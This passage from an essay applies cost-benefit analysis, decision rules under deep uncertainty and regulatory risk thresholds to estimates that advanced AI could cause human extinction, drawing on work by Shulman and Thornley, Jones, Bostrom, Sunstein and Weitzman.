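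Outsiders should also ask what an optimist expects governments to do. A reader of Hanania's post points out that some low estimates probably assume that governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Those estimates would then not prove that restrictions are unnecessary. Some of FRI's concerned participants did lower their forecasts when regulation began to look more likely.

An outsider who still can't choose between the groups can divide their trust. If w is the probability that the concerned group's 20 percent is the better estimate, and the sceptics' 0.12 percent is the only alternative, then:

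credence = w × 20 + (1 − w) × 0.12

With equal trust, the result is 10 percent. To get below 1 percent, w has to be less than about 4.4 percent. This arithmetic can be abused, because a sect that is certain of doom would add a percentage point if you gave it only a 1 percent chance of being right. The weights therefore have to depend on how well people answer objections. But FRI's concerned participants could explain the sceptics' case as well as the sceptics could explain theirs. An outsider who puts the risk below 1 percent on the sceptics' authority has to be more than 95 percent confident in them, and their record on AI so far doesn't justify that.

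## What follows if the 10 percent is taken at face value?

Suppose someone has weighed the disagreement between forecasters and settled on a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 8.2 billion, or 820 million. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this example AI actually kills either everyone or no one, but the expected value allows comparisons with other dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, so 820 million deaths equals about 13 years of deaths from all other causes.

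The calculation doesn't work for ESPAI's 10 percent, which also covers severe disempowerment. Suppose that 4 of the 10 points are for extinction and 6 are for disempowerment without any deaths. The expected deaths are then only 328 million, and the other 6 points need a separate value. If w is how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction, the total loss is:

(0.04 + 0.06 × w) × 8.2 billion

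This is again equivalent to 820 million deaths if w = 1, and to 574 million if w = 0.5. One could estimate w by asking people what risk of death they would accept to avoid disempowerment. The usual economic measures of the value of life can't supply it, because they are based on what people pay to avoid dying. The calculations below are therefore about extinction or mass death.

### What a tenth of a point is worth

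The value of prevention depends on how much it lowers the risk, not just on how large the expected loss is. If nobody could change the 10 percent, it would justify no spending on prevention. A programme that lowers the risk from 10 to 9.9 percent saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, and so does one that lowers it from 1 to 0.9 percent. The level of the risk still matters indirectly, because there is more to remove when it is high. Eliminating one hundredth of the risk saves ten times as many lives in expectation if the risk is 10 percent as it does at 1 percent.

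In the United States alone, which has about 340 million people, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 340,000 lives. At $13 million per life, that is worth about $4.4 trillion, or 15 percent of what the country produces in a year.

The $13 million is a value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this amount by asking people, or by looking at what they pay for bicycle helmets and how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Over that range, the tenth of a point is worth between $2.4 trillion and $5.6 trillion.

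These values are estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. A risk of a tenth of a percentage point is ten times as large, and the $13 million figure implies that every American, including children, would pay $13,000 to eliminate it. Eliminating the whole 10 percent would be worth $1.3 million per person, about 15 years of average national income per head. Most people don't have that much, so the figure can't describe what they would pay and shows only that simple multiplication fails for very large changes in risk.

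The value of a statistical life also treats extinction as many separate deaths. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects his family to survive him and perhaps to live on his savings, but extinction would leave no family. The measure also omits the end of a culture and the loss of people who would have been born later. A calculation for the United States leaves out 96 percent of the people who would die.

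### A cost-benefit test for governments

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this measure to a package of policies against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) into a total risk of 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

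They estimate that their package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe that does happen is at least 5/9, because the world has fewer than 9 billion people. The reduction therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with the lowest official value, $7 million per life, and the highest official discount rate, 7 percent a year, the benefit exceeds the cost:

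181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

They consider it more realistic that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. At $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit would then be over 20 times the cost.

The 17 percent only makes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points seem plausible and doesn't appear in this formula. Shulman and Thornley offer little direct evidence for that reduction. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Someone who accepts a 10 percent risk from AI this decade should find this claim easier to believe, since 0.1 points is only a hundredth of that risk.

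Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The result for the whole package therefore doesn't show that the AI part is worth its cost. On the cautious assumptions above, though, the $10 billion would break even if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. It is less clear whether the money would reduce the risk at all, because some research meant to make AI safer could also make it more capable.

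### How much of a country's income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as COVID-19. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to them, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

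In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. They care only about their own lives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × (value of remaining life / yearly consumption)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

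The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In the baseline, half of the risk remains however much people spend, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years if the initial risk is 1 percent, and 8.3 percent if it is 0.5 percent.

I think these shares are too high. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Under his assumptions, it would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equation seems to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of all ten. The last column of the table counts all ten years and leaves everything else unchanged.

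| Risk over ten years | Best yearly spending in Jones's equation | Best yearly spending with all ten years of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | nothing |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

If this correction is right, someone who takes the 10 percent figure at face value should support spending 15.8 percent of GDP, and someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should support spending nothing.

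The model's answer of "nothing" depends on its assumption that spending lowers the risk very little. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion of US spending would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower risk by at least 20 times as much, though their package also covers wars and pandemics. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars lowers the risk from AI, and this uncertainty affects the answer as much as the choice between 1 and 10 percent does. The published chapter keeps Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. When all ten years of cost are counted, that conclusion requires a larger risk or more effective spending than his baseline assumes.

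### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Besides spending money to reduce the risk, a society could use less AI, but it would then lose the benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a planner who can let AI raise economic growth to 10 percent a year at some risk of killing everyone. In one version, the risk recurs every year the AI runs, and the planner chooses when to stop.

If nothing else makes the economy grow, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as:

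growth from AI > yearly risk of extinction × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises until it is time to stop.

How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, every doubling of income is worth the same. With γ = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and with γ = 3 a quarter as much. The table applies the rule to a yearly risk of 1 percent and a year of life initially worth six times a year's consumption. Under these assumptions, the planner stops when v reaches 10.

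| γ | How long AI runs | Consumption at the end | Total risk accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With γ = 1, the planner accepts far more than a 10 percent chance of extinction in exchange for wealth. With γ = 2, a common value among economists and the one Jones uses in his paper on spending, the planner rejects a 10 percent chance. Two people who expect the same danger and the same growth can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead.

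The rule also overstates the benefits of AI because it assumes that the economy would stop growing without it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include growth that doesn't come from AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

The result changes again if AI helps people live longer. Jones found that relatively large risks can then be worth taking. A second car is worth less than the first, but extra years of healthy life may lose their value much more slowly.

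### The deaths that a delay would cause

Bostrom takes up this possibility. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die within decades if medicine doesn't improve greatly. He considers only existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

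(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33 percent. By the same arithmetic, a 10 percent risk lowers the average person's life expectancy by four years, and a successful AI would have to add about four and a half years to make up for it. That is plausible, since the median LEAP expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, though many people alive today would die too early to benefit.

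These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Another year's wait pays off, roughly, if:

yearly fall in the risk > share of people who die during the year × (1 − risk)

Suppose the risk is 10 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, or 1 percentage point in the first year. Bostrom represents a remaining life of 40 years by a constant chance of dying of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, a year. Waiting a year therefore means a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that has a 90 percent chance of going well, which is a loss of 2.25 points. This is more than the 1 point gained from research, so it is better to launch immediately.

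But 2.5 percent is more than three times the actual death rate. By Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 percent of humanity dies each year. The rate is this low because most deaths come late in life. At that rate, the right-hand side is 0.68 percentage points, and waiting is better. The table shows the best delay for an initial risk of 10 percent, calculated with the formula behind Bostrom's simplest timing model.

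| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Best delay with 2.5% dying each year | Best delay with 0.76% dying each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | none | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0 years | 1.5 years |

The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the delays in the last column, which are years rather than decades, are slightly too long. A long delay isn't justified if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying, or if it is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small enough to go ahead.

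Bostrom also makes the model more cautious by assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. In one case, where the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year, this assumption raises the best delay from zero to 1.1 years.

Bostrom favours moving quickly until a system is finished and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could probably learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban, and he says that his models alone don't support any particular policy.

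The best launch date also differs between people. A 10 percent risk lowers life expectancy by one year for someone with ten years left and by six years for someone with 60 left. Bostrom therefore expects the old and the sick to favour an earlier launch, and he thinks the argument for speed becomes stronger if a government gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

### Whose interests, and whose decision?

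The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it reckless to publish calculations that count only living people and leave future generations for later work. He suspects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a life of a thousand years, would reject the question rather than name even 1 percent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a surgery patient, most of humanity hasn't agreed to the risk, and Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before it is taken.

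In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that people care about things a count of life-years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that people also care about their ageing parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that he considers the interests of living people only one part of a complete moral view. Another reader argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

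I think the objection about consent is the strongest. Even if the gamble raises everyone's life expectancy, that doesn't entitle a company to take it on their behalf. The example of earlier generations is weaker, because under the model a gamble is worth taking only if it is likely enough to succeed, and a medieval alchemist's chance of curing old age was close to zero. But the example does show that the case for the gamble depends heavily on the promised 1,400 years. If superintelligence brought wealth but little extra life, the case for accepting a 10 percent risk would rest on economic growth, and the planner with γ = 2 would reject the gamble.

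### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If humanity would otherwise survive another thousand years with 100 million births a year, 100 billion people would never be born, about 12 times as many as are alive now.

Discounting reduces the weight given to future lives. At 3 percent a year, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years. Governments discount partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. Neither reason obviously makes a death in the distant future less bad.

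The table applies a 10 percent risk to this imagined future. The last column shows how much a one-year delay must lower the risk to save as many lives as are lost by waiting, if AI-driven medicine would have prevented all 62 million deaths that year.

| Who counts | Total lives | Expected loss | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people now alive | 8.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 0.76 points |
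| Future people too, discounted at 3% | 11.5 billion | 1.2 billion | 0.54 points |
| Future people too, discounted at 1% | 18.2 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.34 points |
| Future people too, no discounting | 108.2 billion | 10.8 billion | 0.06 points |

A one-year delay that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is therefore worthwhile if all future people count equally, but not if only people now alive count. The longer the future, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay. Bostrom argued in earlier work that even very long delays can be best when all future people count equally. He also wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

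Shulman and Thornley think such reasoning would justify more than voters in a democracy would accept. A government that followed it consistently might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and would soon lose its voters. Many people also don't think it is a loss if someone is never born. Jones can include future generations by adding a term to the value of survival. According to Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, counting children and grandchildren raises the level of spending Jones finds best from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, though my doubt about how he counts the cost applies to both figures.

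Benefits to people alive today are enough to justify cheap precautions. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the benefit of their package, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which is still more than the cost. A delay of a few years can also be in living people's interest if researchers use it to reduce the risk quickly. A permanent ban is much harder to justify for them. At a 10 percent risk, it makes sense for them only if a successful AI would add less than about four and a half years to their lives and bring few other benefits, or if they value something that life-years don't measure, such as keeping control of their own future.

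## What should a decision-maker do if the number cannot be trusted?

A government can sometimes make a good decision if it knows only whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is above or below a certain level. Break-even analysis can find that level. US agencies use it when they can't put a price on everything a regulation does. Under the definition used by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, analysts work out how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to cover the costs. They can then ask whether benefits that large are plausible.

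With AI, the probability is the part nobody can measure. If a measure removes some share of the risk of extinction, it is worth its cost when the risk is above:

break-even probability = cost per person / (share of the risk removed × value of a life)

### A cheap measure and a costly one

Suppose the United States spends $1 billion, or about $3 per resident, on testing AI systems and investigating accidents, and this removes one thousandth of the risk of extinction over the next ten years. If a life is valued at $13 million, the programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 3 / (0.001 × 13,000,000), which is 0.023 percent, or about 1 in 4,300.

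If a ten-year slowdown in AI development cost the average American $8,000 a year in lost income and removed a fifth of the risk, its break-even probability would be 80,000 / (0.2 × 13,000,000), or 3.1 percent.

| Measure | Cost per person | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth per person at 1% | Worth per person at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing programme | $3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.023% | $130 | $1,300 |
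| Slowdown | $80,000 | 1 in 5 | 3.1% | $26,000 | $260,000 |
| Slowdown that works less well | $80,000 | 1 in 20 | 12.3% | $6,500 | $65,000 |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent should both support the testing programme, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. The sceptics in FRI's eight-week project gave a median estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 0.016 percent per decade, slightly below the threshold. Their estimate would exceed it if the calculation also counted people in other countries, even if it valued them a tenth as much. LeCun could still oppose the programme without contradicting himself.

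For the slowdown, though, credible estimates fall on both sides of the 3.1 percent threshold, so it is worth its cost at 10 percent but not at 1 percent. Even a precise probability wouldn't settle the matter, because the result also depends on how much of the risk the slowdown removes. If it removed only a twentieth, as in the last row, it would not be worth its cost even at 10 percent. The true thresholds for a slowdown are probably higher than the table suggests, because the $13 million figure comes from much smaller changes in risk and the cost leaves out people who would die because medicine advanced more slowly.

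Sunstein (2024) describes the same limit in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even if it doesn't know where in that range the benefits fall. But break-even analysis gives no answer if the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more and nobody can assign probabilities, which may be the case for advanced AI.

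### Three policies and an unknown probability

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which no single probability can be well justified. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, gives runaway AI as an example and warns that leaving unquantified catastrophes out of an analysis could seriously skew it. Researchers have proposed several rules for such cases but haven't agreed on one, according to Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022).

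To compare the rules, suppose a government can let companies build advanced AI freely, let them proceed in stages with a test before each stage, or ban advanced AI. The numbers below are invented and measure how good or bad each result is compared with a ban. The last three columns give the expected value if the chance that people can't control the AI is 1, 10 or 20 percent.

| Policy | If people can control the AI | If they can't | At 1% | At 10% | At 20% |
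| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build freely | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 | −120 |
| Build in stages | 80 | −300 | 76 | 42 | 4 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who trusts a probability can choose the option with the highest expected value. That option is building freely below about 3 percent, building in stages between about 3 and 21 percent, and a ban above about 21 percent. The rules below are for a government that trusts only a range of probabilities, or none at all.

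One old suggestion is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary. If the list is just "people keep control" and "people lose control", the chance of losing control is 50 percent, which favours a ban. Splitting the first item into five ways of keeping control lowers that chance to one in six, and building in stages then looks best.

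### Preparing for the worst case

Under the maximin rule, the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, this is the ban, because its worst outcome is 0, compared with −300 and −1,000 for the other policies.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for cases where the probabilities are unknown, the person choosing cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes she could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is the sensible choice, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so a government needn't ban a technology just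 because someone can imagine it causing a disaster.

AI fits two of Rawls's conditions fairly well, but probably not the one about gains. Few people would regard cures for most diseases as a small gain. Gardiner's principle could justify giving up the last 20 points of benefit in the table, but using it to justify giving up all 100 is much harder.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse, since it means rejecting a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that the rule is for cases where nobody knows that the chance is tiny. His reply doesn't help a government that knows the risk is between 1 and 20 percent. Maximin would require that government to ban AI, and would require the same if the range were between one and two in a billion.

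Maximin would also be ruinous as a general policy. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and can eliminate each one at a high cost. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on eliminating a few of these catastrophes and have nothing left for lesser disasters that are 90 percent likely.

His own alternative, set out in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006), is less strict. He argues for special precautions against worst cases, partly because people underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and partly because politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later. In a later article, he considers how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much a society would lose by preventing it. In the example, moving from building freely to building in stages makes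 the worst case 700 points better and gives up 20 points of possible gain. Moving on to a ban improves the worst case by another 300 points and gives up 80. The principle therefore clearly supports stages. It doesn't settle whether to go on to a ban, and Sunstein accepts that the hardest cases require judgement.

A stronger precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe, can't guide a choice if every option might cause one. Banning AI could also end in catastrophe if an engineered pathogen might kill everyone and only advanced AI could produce a vaccine in time. The worst outcome of a ban would then also be −1,000, so the principle would forbid both building AI and not building it. Sunstein makes this objection in *Paralyzing Principle*, where he writes that universal precaution forbids every step, "including no step at all".

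A more careful definition of the precautionary principle does not necessarily avoid such problems. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions conflict with other reasonable requirements on decisions, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends the proof to cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared.

### Deciding with a range

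A government with an imprecise credence of 1 to 20 percent has more information than maximin uses. Under a cautious rule, it should calculate each policy's expected value at every probability in that range and choose the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest values are −120 for building freely, 4 for building in stages and 0 for a ban, so under this rule it should build in stages.

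This rule's weakness is that it depends on only one end of the range. If an adviser persuades the government to raise the top of the range from 20 to 22 percent, the lowest value for stages falls to about −4 and the rule recommends a ban. The policy would then depend on whether the most pessimistic credible expert's estimate is 20 or 22 percent, and nobody else's estimate would matter.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any policy that is best at some probability in the range. It rules out the ban, because a ban is best only above 21 percent. But it permits both building freely and building in stages, so it doesn't settle the choice a government would most want help with.

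### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for problems such as planning a region's water supply when nobody can predict the climate. Analysts start with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. They simulate it in thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it or add a safeguard. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

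In the example, the staged policy falls at most 13 points short of the best policy when the risk is between 1 and 20 percent, with the largest gap at 1 percent. Building freely falls short by up to 124 points and a ban by up to 89. The analysts would then vary the other assumptions. Suppose the tests often miss dangerous behaviour, so that the staged policy loses 900 points instead of 300. A ban then beats it at any risk above about 8 percent. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests, so the government could pay for independent tests or plan a halt in case the tests fail.

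This is more useful than a bare recommendation, but the method still depends on probabilities, because somebody has to decide which futures to simulate and what counts as acceptable. An analyst who included many futures with a 40 percent risk would find that a ban is the robust choice, and one who left out every future with a risk above 2 percent would find little wrong with building freely. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates, also have to decide where that range should end.

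### Paying to keep options open

If a decision can't be undone and better information may be coming, waiting has value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this to buying an option, because a regulator gives something up now to be able to prevent an irreversible harm later. For AI, this might mean installing equipment that can shut down a data centre, or barring companies from releasing a model for anyone to download until others have tested it, since nobody can recall the copies.

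Information has a value that one can calculate. Suppose a test would detect half of all uncontrollable systems before anyone builds them, and never raises a false alarm. If the risk is 10 percent, there is a 5 percent chance that the test finds the danger and the government bans the system, a 5 percent chance that it misses the danger, and a 90 percent chance that there is nothing to find. With stages as the policy after a clean result:

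0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × (−300) + 0.05 × 0 = 57

Without the test, the best policy was worth 42, so the test is worth 15 points. The same calculation gives 5 points if the risk is 1 percent and 30 if it is 20 percent. A government should run the test if doing so uses up less than 5 points of value, whichever of these risk estimates is right.

The objection to waiting is that it can do harm. Sunstein notes that many people can die during a delay, as in a pandemic, and that regulators usually can't calculate whether waiting is worthwhile because they lack the information they are waiting for. With AI, the most informative test of a dangerous system may require building it. And if a takeover came suddenly, the warning might come too late to act on.

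### Can a small chance of disaster be infinitely bad?

Economists normally judge unlikely disasters by their expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that this loss is infinite under some conditions, a result he called the dismal theorem.

Nobody has enough experience of extreme disasters to know how quickly they become rarer as they get worse. This uncertainty gives the probabilities a fat tail, meaning that they fall slowly as the disasters get worse. An extra dollar also matters more to people the poorer they are. With γ = 2, the common value from Jones's models, it matters four times as much each time consumption halves.

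Suppose each further halving of the world's consumption is half as likely as the one before but makes a dollar worth four times as much. Each halving then adds ½ × 4 = 2 times as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for such times. The contributions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and their sum is infinite. If each halving is only an eighth as likely as the one before, the contributions are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they add up to 2. Weitzman showed that the infinite case follows from ordinary statistical reasoning about an unknown spread of outcomes, however much data people collect.

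Weitzman kept the amount society should pay finite by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much people value the survival of civilisation. The result then depends on that value. If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption, his formula implies that people should give up 83 percent of what they consume to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is worth 100 years, they should give up 33 percent. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the other disasters to which the theorem might apply, though he considered climate change more pressing. He also wondered whether people who took his principle too literally would freeze all progress.

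Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including unlimited losses. Someone who accepts that losses are unlimited would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin if prevention is expensive enough. Weitzman had anticipated this objection and answered that capping losses replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on the cap.

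Nordhaus also used records for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and a second dataset, to estimate how quickly economic collapses become rarer as they get worse. He concluded that the tail wasn't fat enough for the theorem to hold. His estimates imply that each further halving of output was between about a fifth and a twentieth as likely as the one before, so with γ = 2 the sum is finite. *Testing the dismal theorem* similarly found that two of three widely used climate models don't support the theorem. This evidence is of little use for AI, because we can't estimate the chance that everyone dies from records of countries that had wars and depressions.

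His best argument is that a policy decision should depend on how much an action changes the expected loss. Even if the expected loss from asteroids were infinite, it wouldn't matter to a decision if nothing could prevent the worst collisions. Likewise, if both building AI and banning it leave some chance of extinction, both have an infinite expected loss, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over the other.

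Someone who believes the 10 percent figure doesn't need the theorem. For that person, extinction is one of the main possible outcomes, and multiplying its probability by the harm it would cause already justifies a large effort.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. In the dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a great reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, eventually to 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. However small a probability Pascal gives to the promise, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

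Fanaticism is the view that Pascal should pay, because a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain, modest benefit. Most people find this absurd. One way out is to set an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Another is to say that the mugger's promise becomes less believable as the promised reward grows, perhaps faster than the reward increases.

At a probability of 10 percent, or even 0.1 percent, the case for concern about AI does not depend on an enormous imaginary reward, so people who dismiss it as Pascal's mugging are wrong. A 10 percent chance is higher than the chance of rolling a total of four with two dice. People insure their houses against fires with about a 0.1 percent chance of happening, and 0.1 percent of everyone now alive is 8.2 million people.

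The comparison fits one person's effect on the risk better. Suppose 5,000 people work on the testing programme from the start of this section. If the risk is 10 percent, the programme lowers it by 1 in 10,000, so each worker's share is 1 in 50 million. That is about as unlikely as casting the deciding vote in a large national election. Each share is still worth 164 expected lives (8.2 billion divided by 50 million), and the programme as a whole has a much larger chance of making a difference. So a tiny individual share doesn't by itself make something a mugging if there is good reason to think the joint effort works.

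Bostrom's claim about reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is closer to a Pascal's mugging. Counting only people now alive, the reduction saves 82 lives in expectation. He values it at 100 million lives or more, almost entirely because he includes people who might live in the distant future. An argument like this starts to resemble the mugger's if its supporters answer every doubt about the probability by adding more future people. When the change in risk is this small, it is also hard to tell whether someone's work lowers the risk or raises it, for example by helping companies build more capable systems.

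### Risks that societies already accept

A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, or 1 in 95. If the 10 percent is spread over the period to 2100, it is about 0.14 percent a year, or 1 in 700. A decision-maker can compare these figures with the limits on yearly risk that regulators have set in other industries.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several such limits. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and the risk is "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under US rules, aircraft failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The table converts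 this to a year spent entirely in the air. The limit for new nuclear stations comes from The Independent's *Parliament and Politics*. The figures for natural deaths and road accidents come from IET's *Nuclear safety* and are several decades old.

| Risk of death | Per year |
| --- | --- |
| AI, if 10% within ten years | 1 in 95 |
| AI, if 10% by 2100 | 1 in 700 |
| Natural causes at age 40 | 1 in 700 |
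| Road accidents | 1 in 10,000 |
| UK nuclear plants, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| New UK nuclear stations, upper limit | 1 in 100,000 |
| A year in the air at the US limit | 1 in 114,000 |
| UK nuclear plants, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Hubinger's estimate is therefore more than 100 times the UK's upper limit for nuclear plants, and it is still 14 times the limit if the 10 percent is spread to 2100. A risk of 0.1 percent over ten years would be at the limit. Other official criteria are looser. Water Power Magazine's *Table 3* lists 1 in 1,000 a year for dams in Canada, which is close to the AI risk when spread to 2100.

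The comparison is imperfect, partly because engineers estimate a reactor's risk from tests and records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the AI figure is a personal judgement. A limit of 1 in 10,000 is only useful if someone can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, and nobody has shown that they can do this for AI.

The benefits differ too. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, but there may be no substitute for an AI that cures diseases. Koessler and colleagues say that greater benefits can justify a looser limit. But the UK limit protects one person living near one plant, and regulators often set separate, stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry, and no regulator has a limit for accidents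 that kill everyone.

Also, no single party could be held to a global limit. An inspector can close a reactor that breaks the rules, but the 10 percent is the combined risk from many companies in several countries, and closing one company might leave most of the risk in place.

### Probability limits in AI rules

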